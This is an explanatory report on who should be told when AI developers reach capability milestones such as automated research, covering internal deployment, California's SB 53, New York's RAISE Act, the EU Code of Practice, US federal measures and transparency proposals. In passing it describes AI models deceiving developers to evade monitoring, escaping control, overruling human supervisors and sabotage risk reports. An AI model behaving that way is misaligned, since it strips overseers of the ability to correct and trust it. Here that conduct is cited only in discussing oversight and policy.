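# Who should be told when an AI developer reaches a capability milestone: the public or only the government?

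## What is a capability milestone, and who could be told about one?

A capability milestone is a stated level of ability in an AI system that, once reached, calls for a report, a safeguard or both. Some milestones concern a danger, such as a model finding and exploiting security flaws without help. Others concern the pace of AI research. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached what it calls the "automated research intern". This is an AI that can carry out a clearly specified piece of research that would take an experienced person several days, while staff direct and correct it. *Living One Model Ahead*, by the newsletter writer Liberty (2026), reports the company's figure that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

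OpenAI chose to tell the public about that milestone. It could instead have told a government office in confidence, a few outside experts, or only those the law required it to tell. The law leaves developers a good deal of discretion. The dispute over who should be told, and how much, has sharpened because the strongest models now do much of their work inside the companies that built them, where outsiders cannot examine them.

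### Why a milestone comes before a release

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) used the term only for xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

These companies use a new model on their own projects before they sell access to it, and sometimes they never sell access. This is called internal deployment, but papers differ on how broadly to define it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) restricts it to systems available only within the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that performs "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure,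 even if outsiders can use the same model. The broader definition suits questions of disclosure better, because a model on public sale may also be writing its developer's training code, and the narrower definition excludes that use.

Much of this in-house work is AI research automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines this as using AI for parts of the research process: generating and ranking ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. It ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to a team of AI agents doing all of the research.

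A model reaches a capability milestone as soon as training gives it the ability in question, but its release depends on other work. This includes building classifiers that catch misuse, designing the interface, securing the deployment with cloud partners, and dealing with lawyers and the press, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). A company may also decide against a general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

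Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release because the models a company uses internally today help determine which products the public gets later, and when.

Even the company may be slow to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Stix and colleagues point out that the public learns what a released system can do at launch or shortly after, but that outsiders don't know whether developers test their internal systems the same way. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the evaluation nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

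### How long outsiders stay in the dark

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that developers typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He gave no calculation for the guess, which appeared in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, and he expected companies to wait longer once their systems could automate research.

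Since then, dates have become available for some models. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). For GPT-5, the paper gives only the three weeks that METR had the model before release, and notes that OpenAI's own testing may have run longer. Mythos Preview is the best documented of the three. An early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April.

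These measurements all start later than Kokotajlo's, which begins when the ability first exists, so each figure is a minimum. Still, Delaney and colleagues think the internal-only period has generally shortened since GPT-4. For a commercial release in 2025 or 2026, the best single estimate is probably near the short end of Kokotajlo's range, or a little below it.

That is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Patel argues, a fixed number of weeks covers more progress as research speeds up. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If so, a six-week lead in late 2026 covers about as much progress as a twelve-week lead did in late 2025.

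The number of weeks could also grow again. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become reluctant to release models that materially speed up AI research, because competitors would get the same help. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while nobody else could use it, and that it let his team bring some plans forward by six months. Safety fears could also delay releases. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and an argument over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

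### How to tell that a model has crossed one

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for AI research automation and discuss each one's weaknesses and how sensitive its numbers would be. Four kinds of measure are most common in milestones.

Benchmark scores are the easiest measure of capability. A developer runs the model on a fixed set of problems in an area such as software engineering or the replication of published research, and reports the share it solves. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of these scores as low because companies like to advertise good results, though a company with weak results can leave them out. But benchmark problems are more neatly defined than real research, and they leak into training data. Tests also become less informative as models improve. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, saturated all of the company's cybersecurity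 evaluations.

A second measure is the length of task that a model can complete. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, often 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on work that takes a skilled person ten hours. Part of the measure's appeal is that people can extrapolate it. One frontier-lab researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 considered a 40-hour horizon an important benchmark. The researcher put it perhaps five doublings away, at about four months each, and said one could "put it on a calendar".

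Research speed-up is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to measure. Asking staff is a cheap way to estimate it. Anthropic's employees reported a mean fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, but people judge their own productivity imperfectly, and a researcher who writes code four times as fast does not make AI progress four times as fast if experiments still have to wait for computing power. Controlled comparisons of people working alone, people working with AI and AI working alone are more objective but expensive. METR's estimate for Anthropic drew on internal data that few outsiders have seen. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is a milestone of this type, and the company said in an amended securities filing of November 2026 that it had met it.

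The last measure is how much work goes ahead without human review. Chan and colleagues suggest a permission list, which sets out the actions AI systems may take and the level of human approval each one needs, including none. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what proportion of changes to their training pipeline a human expert reviews. These measures depend on a company's conduct as much as on a model's ability. A manager can change the results by dropping a sign-off requirement, even if the model stays the same, and a milestone based only on capability tests would not reflect that change.

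Who can be told about a milestone depends partly on how it is measured. Developers can publish benchmark scores without much harm. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for AI involvement in high-stakes decisions, the division of computing power between research activities, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research. They suggest that governments could publish only industry-wide aggregates of this information.

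A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a threshold becomes, the less closely it tracks the danger it was meant to capture. For example, a score of 90% on a named test is easy to verify but may mean little. A milestone such as "AI is substantially accelerating our research" means a lot, but two honest people can disagree about whether it has been reached.

### What 25 researchers expected

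The best evidence of AI researchers' views on this comes from those interviews. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

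In their abstract, Field and colleagues write that 17 of the 25 participants expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use at AI companies or governments. The body of the paper reports a lower count on a narrower question, whether companies would release models able to accelerate AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it depended on the company or the circumstances. The paper does not reconcile the two figures, so "many participants expected this" is a safer summary than "two-thirds expected this," which relies on the higher count.

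Twelve participants mentioned competitive advantage as a reason to hold back a model, and ten mentioned scarce computing power, which earns a company more when it runs research than when it serves customers. Ten mentioned financial pressure against holding back, because it is expensive and developers depend on investors who want to see revenue. Seven thought governments might intervene.

The abstract and body also differ on the finding that matters most for disclosure. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured "transparency-based mitigations". In the body, five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked directly. Both can be true, because a person can want more transparency and also want firm limits. But the smaller, more specific claim about five participants deserves more weight, because the paper gives no count for "almost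 all", the first author devised the coding scheme alone, and an AI system sorted the answers behind the charts.

Neither number shows who should be told. The interview script has 14 core questions, on what automation would look like, whether companies would deploy such systems, what the risks are and what might reduce them, but none is about who should receive a report. The ideas that came up most, such as mandatory reporting on research automation and more visibility into internal deployments, could involve either public disclosure or confidential reports to government. Field and colleagues add in a footnote that participants who spoke of "internal" models generally meant models withheld from the public, not necessarily from government agencies. Some of those who predicted secrecy may therefore have assumed that officials would know about the models.

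### Two scales: audience and content

An AI developer that reaches a capability milestone has to decide what to disclose as well as whether to tell the public or only the government.

A developer could tell an executive agency, the legislature, outside evaluators such as METR, a wider group of vetted researchers, rival developers, or everyone. Publication reaches rivals and foreign governments along with citizens, while a confidential report to "the government" may reach one office and no elected representative outside it. Kokotajlo expects something like this confidential arrangement by default, with only a few teams inside a company, its leadership, and selected people in the White House knowing. He compares it to the Manhattan Project, which the Soviet Union learned about even though it was kept secret from Congress.

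A developer can disclose a milestone in varying levels of detail. The least it can share is the fact that a model has reached the milestone. It can add a judgment of what this means for risk, and then the evidence (test results, usage data and incident records) from which someone else could reach a different judgment. The fullest disclosure is access to the model, so that the recipient can run new tests. A safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, combines a judgment with however much evidence the developer chooses to include.

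Recent cases and proposals fall all over the resulting grid.

| Case or proposal | Audience | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "research intern" announcement, 2026 | Everyone | The bare fact and a few figures |
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased Claude model, 2026 | Everyone | A demonstration, without access |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected cybersecurity partners | Access |
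| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Everyone | A verdict and some of the evidence |
| The same assessment | METR | Extensive non-public evidence |
| Insider-threat reporting proposed by Delaney and colleagues | Regulators | Evidence, in a confidential annex |
| Patel's proposed rule | Everyone | Access for 90 days before the model may help build its successor |

Kokotajlo's proposal would give different groups different levels of access. Everyone would see the developer's best internal scores and its safety case, and at least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models. The developer would keep the weights secure, because a thief could use those files to run a copy. Charnock and colleagues are more cautious, proposing summaries for the public and sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties.

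An agency told only, in confidence, that a threshold has been crossed knows less than a newspaper reader who has seen METR's published conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check those conclusions.

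## Who must be told today?

None of the main rules on frontier AI requires a developer to announce that an unreleased model has reached a capability milestone. In December 2026, a large developer in California must send a state office a confidential summary of the risks it sees in its own use of its models. This is about the most that developers must report on internal progress. Most other duties begin only when someone outside the company gets the model.

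To see the gaps, suppose a company with offices in San Francisco and New York sells AI models in Europe and earns several billion dollars a year. On 10 December 2026 it concludes that a new model, which only its own staff use, has doubled the pace of its AI research. The company has no release date for the model and has joined every voluntary scheme open to it.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, including the example company, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million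 in the previous calendar year.

Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework on its website, explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them and chooses safeguards. The framework must cover decisions to release a model or use it extensively in-house, as well as the risk that a model used in-house gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

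The public can therefore read a company's thresholds in its framework, but can't learn from it when a model crosses one. The example company could publish a promise to tighten security once a model doubles its research pace, then do so without telling anyone. The public might find out indirectly if the milestone led the company to rewrite its framework. If it did so on 10 December, it would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change by 9 January.

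The public learns test results from a separate transparency report, which a developer posts before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list basics such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

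The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the Office in writing, without needing its agreement. If the example company sent its last summary on 1 December, the next would be due on 1 March 2027, 81 days after it learned of the milestone. At double its old pace, the company would make more than five months' worth of progress in those 81 days.

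Even then, the summary might not mention the milestone. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Faster AI research is not on that list. The company could conclude that its model is unlikely to do any of these things and send a truthful summary that leaves out the doubling. The company would be more likely to include the doubling if its framework, which it writes itself, treated research speed as a source of risk.

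The doubling by itself would not count as a "critical safety incident" either. A developer must report those within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger. The company would have to file a report if the model had deceived it to get around its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

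Few people will read the summary, because the Office must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and the California Public Records Act does not apply to those reports. The Office and the state attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but this power does not cover internal-use summaries. Nor does the anonymised annual report on incidents that the Office must produce from 1 January 2027. SB 53 gives officials no legal basis for sharing a summary, though they might find one elsewhere.

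Employees have somewhat more choice about whom to tell. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical-safety risks if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law. It does not protect them if they go to a journalist.

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, and it must keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve the redaction beforehand. This rule doesn't cover the confidential summaries, but the developer decides what goes into them. SB 53 gives the Office no express power to demand the full assessment. Only the attorney general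 can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

### Does SB 53's public report apply if no third party gets the model?

The example company does not have to publish a transparency report. A developer must publish one when it "deploys" a model, which the California Legislature defines as letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Employees using the model for the company's work are not third parties in any ordinary sense.

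The narrow reading, which doesn't count internal use as deployment, is much stronger than the broader one. The legislature wrote of a decision to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", which treats the two as different things. It also created a separate confidential channel for internal use, and explained that publishing the assessments sent through it could threaten public safety. The broader reading has some support, because the legislature told courts to construe the act liberally and its findings stress the need to alert the public to serious risks. But a court that adopted it would have to ignore both the act's wording and the legislature's reason for keeping those assessments confidential.

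Releases to small groups of outsiders are harder to classify. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so a release to a single customer should count as a deployment. On this reading, Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity partners looks like one too. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count, so a company could let METR examine its model for months without triggering the report.

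SB 53 counts affiliates when measuring a developer's revenue but does not define "third party." A developer could therefore argue that lending its model to a sister company is not giving it to a third party, and the attorney general could argue the opposite. A similar question arises when a contractor uses the model for ordinary office work, because the exception covers only development and evaluation.

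Releasing something that the model helped to make would not trigger a report on the model itself. If the example company's staff use the model to write an app, customers receive only the app. If they use it to train a better model and sell that one, the company must report on the new model, but it does not have to describe the older one or say how much it sped up the research.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so on 10 December the example company does not yet have to tell New York anything.

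The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's closely, with the same definition of deployment and nearly the same rules on frameworks, transparency reports and redaction. Its quarterly confidential summaries of risk from internal use go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If the first three-month period starts the day the act takes effect, the first summary could arrive as late as the end of March 2027.

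New York's office has more freedom than California's in handling what it receives. A developer that wants a schedule other than three months needs the office's agreement. The office may pass internal-use summaries and incident reports to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state attorney general. From 2028 it will report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, and it may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, provided it does not compromise trade secrets or security. It can also consider new reporting or publication requirements by making rules, so it could require notice of a research milestone without a new statute.

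The act appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports on internal-use assessments from the state's freedom-of-information law but cites section 1421, while the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature evidently meant it, but someone requesting the reports might still argue that it doesn't cover them.

New York's act also depends more on geography, covering only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It probably covers the example company's model if staff in the company's New York office use it. A developer that kept an internal model entirely out of the state might not have to report on it there.

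Illinois has also enacted a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress had not overridden these laws by early December 2026, though members of both chambers had drafted bills to do so. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), drafted by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In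 *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so they stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

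A federal statute could pre-empt SB 53. If it did so without a federal substitute, it would remove the only notice about internal use that the example company must now give to any American authority outside New York and, possibly, Illinois. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and this exception may matter sooner. If the company had a defence contract that forbade it to disclose the model's abilities, it could argue that it need not describe them to California.

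### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which these companies can follow to show that they meet their legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

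Signatories give the fullest account to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. By the time they place a model on the EU market, they must give the office a report on its capabilities, the systemic risks they found and the safeguards they adopted. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report at once. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy unless national-security law requires redactions. That exception could matter to an American company if the US government classified some of its findings.

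The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only when and to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

The Code is more specific than SB 53 about research automation. It lists automating AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider when looking for systemic risks. The report must also describe how the company has used the model, including in developing other models. If the example company eventually sold its model in Europe, the AI Office should therefore learn that staff had used it for research, and might learn how much it had helped.

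Before a sale, the AI Office could be warned in two ways. Signatories send it their safety framework, unredacted, within five business days of confirming the framework or an update to it. The framework includes estimates of when a model will exceed the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. If the example company had defined a tier by research speed-up, the AI Office might have had a rough forecast of the milestone. Companies must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, so officials might know that the model exists.

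It is uncertain whether that notice is compulsory for a model that never leaves the company. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the example model has only done research. But one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, which exempts some models used for purely internal processes, says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could rely on that passage, but the research exemption would be harder to overcome because it is in the binding text.

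Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office will still most likely receive no report on the doubling from the example company in December.

### Washington

The US federal government once had a reporting rule that started earlier than California's or Europe's. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about the most powerful models they were training or planned to train. They had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of safety tests. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, but it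 had not finalised that proposal when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Executive Order 14110 would have applied to the example model months before anyone measured its effect on research, because the duty to report began with training. The Commerce Department would have known that the model was coming and how it performed in safety tests, while the public would have received nothing. Even the department might not have learned of the doubling, since the order did not require developers to report research speed.

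The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 took almost the opposite approach. Sixteen companies at first, and later others, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. They also promised to be open with the public about how they applied the frameworks, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to share more sensitive details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. A company that took the promise seriously might have published the example milestone, but nobody could force it to. The California Legislature turned part of the promise into law in SB 53, noting in its findings that developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient.

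The federal scheme now closest to Biden's Executive Order 14110 is voluntary. Under an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the government can vet the national-security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release (Newsday, 2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as closely mirroring the Biden requirement. The two differ for internal models, however, because a review timed from a release date cannot be scheduled if the company plans no release.

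Outsiders also cannot check the details. The administration reportedly finalised the framework for these reviews in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups urged the president to release it. Until the framework is published, the public cannot tell whether participating companies have also agreed to tell officials about models they keep for themselves.

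On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes four layers: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and its "morally binding" status gives nobody a right to sue.

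The deadlines came later. The White House AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It then met the six companies, which agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

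If the example company keeps to these dates, its auditor could learn of the doubling within weeks, and its directors could discuss it in January. Both would happen before California's summary in March, and an auditor with good access might learn far more. But the company hires the auditor, and none of the four layers requires publication. The auditor's findings might also go to the government, depending on the terms the task force and companies agree on. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and that board could be told too.

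Securities law might also make a milestone public, as it did when Anthropic disclosed in a share-offering document that it had met its own threshold. A listed American company does not have to announce every important fact as it happens, but its filings must not mislead investors by omission. If the example company were listed, its lawyers would have to consider whether a reasonable investor would care that research had doubled in speed. Investors probably would, but the company could describe the change in one sentence, without the evidence a safety researcher would want.

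Only two of the rules and promises below are compulsory, in force and clearly applicable to the example model on 10 December 2026. Both are Californian. One requires a published framework, which need not reveal that the model has reached the milestone, and the other requires a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

| Regime | Audience | Content | Timing | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
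| SB 53: framework | Everyone | Thresholds, tests and safeguards, including for internal use | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Developer, with a justification |
| SB 53: transparency report | Everyone | Summaries of risk assessments and results | By the time a third party gets the model for use | Developer, with a justification |
| SB 53: internal-use summary | California Office of Emergency Services | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | No redaction rule; developer writes the summary |
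| RAISE Act: public documents, from 1 January 2027 | Everyone | Much as in California | Much as in California | Developer, with a justification |
| RAISE Act: internal-use summary, from 1 January 2027 | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which may share it with other government bodies | Much as in California | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | No redaction rule; developer writes the summary |
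| EU Code: full report | AI Office | Capabilities, risks, safeguards and uses, including in AI development | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with a possible 15-business-day delay | Developer, only where national-security law requires it |
| EU Code: published summary | Everyone, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | High-level results and safeguards | No fixed date | Developer |
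| June 2026 federal framework (voluntary) | Federal government | Access for national-security vetting | Up to 30 days before release | Unclear; framework unpublished |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Company's board and outside auditor; others unclear | Internal controls, monitoring and audits | Auditors by 31 December 2026; control standards by 31 January 2027 | Unclear |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Commerce Department | Training plans, security of weights, safety-test results | From the planning of training onwards | No public version to redact |
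| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | Everyone, with more detail for governments | Frameworks, thresholds and how companies apply them | Frameworks by February 2025 | Company |

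## Why tell the public and independent researchers?

No current rule requires a developer to tell the public that an unreleased model has doubled the pace of its research. People who want developers to announce such milestones argue that outsiders would catch mistakes, that officials need advice from someone other than the developer's staff, that the science is too young to rely on judgments made in private, and that people deserve warning of changes that could upend their lives. A public statement that a model has reached the milestone would be enough to address some of these concerns. Addressing the others requires giving detailed evidence to people who can analyse it, and an announcement alone would do almost nothing.

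### The Kokotajlo and Ball proposals

In October 2024, two people who disagreed about AI regulation published a joint plan for openness, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, had supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that Newsom had just vetoed. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, had criticised the bill. They agreed that nobody could sensibly write rules, or decide against them, while the public and many experts did not know what the companies were building.

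They proposed four measures, which a government could require or companies could adopt by choice:

1. A developer tells the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one.
2. It publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
3. It publishes its safety cases, with redactions if necessary, so that scientists and the public can respond. No regulator has to approve them.
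4. The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks.

The announcement of a new capability would cover what the model can do but not how the developer achieved it. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ball said he didn't want the companies' intellectual property to become common property, because it matters to national security and the economy, and because taking it would distort the companies' incentives. The distinction makes sense because a training recipe would help a rival company a lot but be of little use to a voter deciding whether AI needs new laws. Knowing that the capability exists is much more useful to the voter than to the rival, although the rival does learn that the goal is reachable.

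Kokotajlo and Ball also suggested that the federal government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. With only about five frontier developers, readers could easily guess which one it was. An anonymous notice could work as a warning, but it wouldn't hold anyone to account, because readers couldn't check whether the company then did what its safety plan promised.

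The plan's bigger weakness is that the developer decides when the duty begins. A company that sets its threshold high, or puts off the test, has nothing to announce. Ball answered that companies would have to publish their safety plans, so readers could see the thresholds. California has since required large developers to publish such plans, but not to announce when a model crosses a threshold.

Ball wanted no government audits, so enforcement would depend on whistleblowers. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, objected that a company could push out the likely whistleblowers first. Ball replied that about 250 people really matter in this work, that companies can't easily lose many of them, and that many would speak up. He called this a bet. Kokotajlo agreed that whistleblowers were not a complete solution, and Labenz still wanted the law to require outside testing.

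By April 2025 Kokotajlo had gone further. He wanted developers to publish their internal scores and a safety case, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. Developers would have to post scores once a model reached a set result on chosen benchmarks. The researchers would look for flaws and study alignment, meaning whether a model's goals match those its developer intended. The developer would invite comments on the safety case, and employees could criticise it online without clearing their posts first. He also wanted chief executives to promise publicly that they would not build human-level AI in secret. These measures would let outsiders test a developer's safety claims, whereas the 2024 plan would only have told them that a milestone had been reached.

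### Would more reviewers find more errors?

Kokotajlo made his main argument for openness in that April 2025 essay, written for the AI Futures Project. It is about AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, but most of it applies to any model that a developer trusts with its research. The argument has four premises:

- If a developer keeps such a system secret, only a few dozen people will work on whether it is trustworthy, and a similarly small group will act on their reports.
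- These people will make mistakes, because nobody can yet predict what goals training will give a model, or measure them reliably afterwards.
- Some of those mistakes will be very hard to undo, because a capable model with the wrong goals may try to stop people from noticing.
- Outsiders would catch errors that insiders miss.

Kokotajlo concludes that developers should open their safety cases and models to outside study while the models are still internal. He expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. He does not show how he got those figures, but they are plausible as a headcount, since 10,000 researchers are 200 times as many as a team of 50. The number of errors found would rise by much less, because many of the researchers would spend only a few hours on the work and hundreds of them would find the same flaw.

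Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, offers some first-hand evidence that outsiders catch what insiders miss. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR prepared its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the companies could redact whatever they had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the answers. When METR could finally talk to a wider circle of peers, those peers raised a whole set of new considerations. METR's staff specialize in assessing AI risk, so if they benefited from wider discussion, a government office probably would too. Still, this is one participant's account, and Cotra doesn't say whether the new points changed any of METR's conclusions.

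Labenz gave a smaller example on the podcast. Kokotajlo had said that the closest thing OpenAI had to a technical plan for aligning AGI was a short appendix to a 2023 paper by its safety researchers. The paper tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as people would have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Labenz, who didn't work at OpenAI, had read it. As he remembered it, the best results came from making the strong model more willing to overrule its weak teacher. He pointed out that humans would be the weak teacher. Kokotajlo was more hopeful about the method, though he didn't expect it to work either. He valued the paper because people could criticise it.

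Some developers already publish safety arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR. Its August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) discussed that report section by section, including an episode in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

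The closest reviews have come from a few specialists who saw more than the public did. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve it in places.

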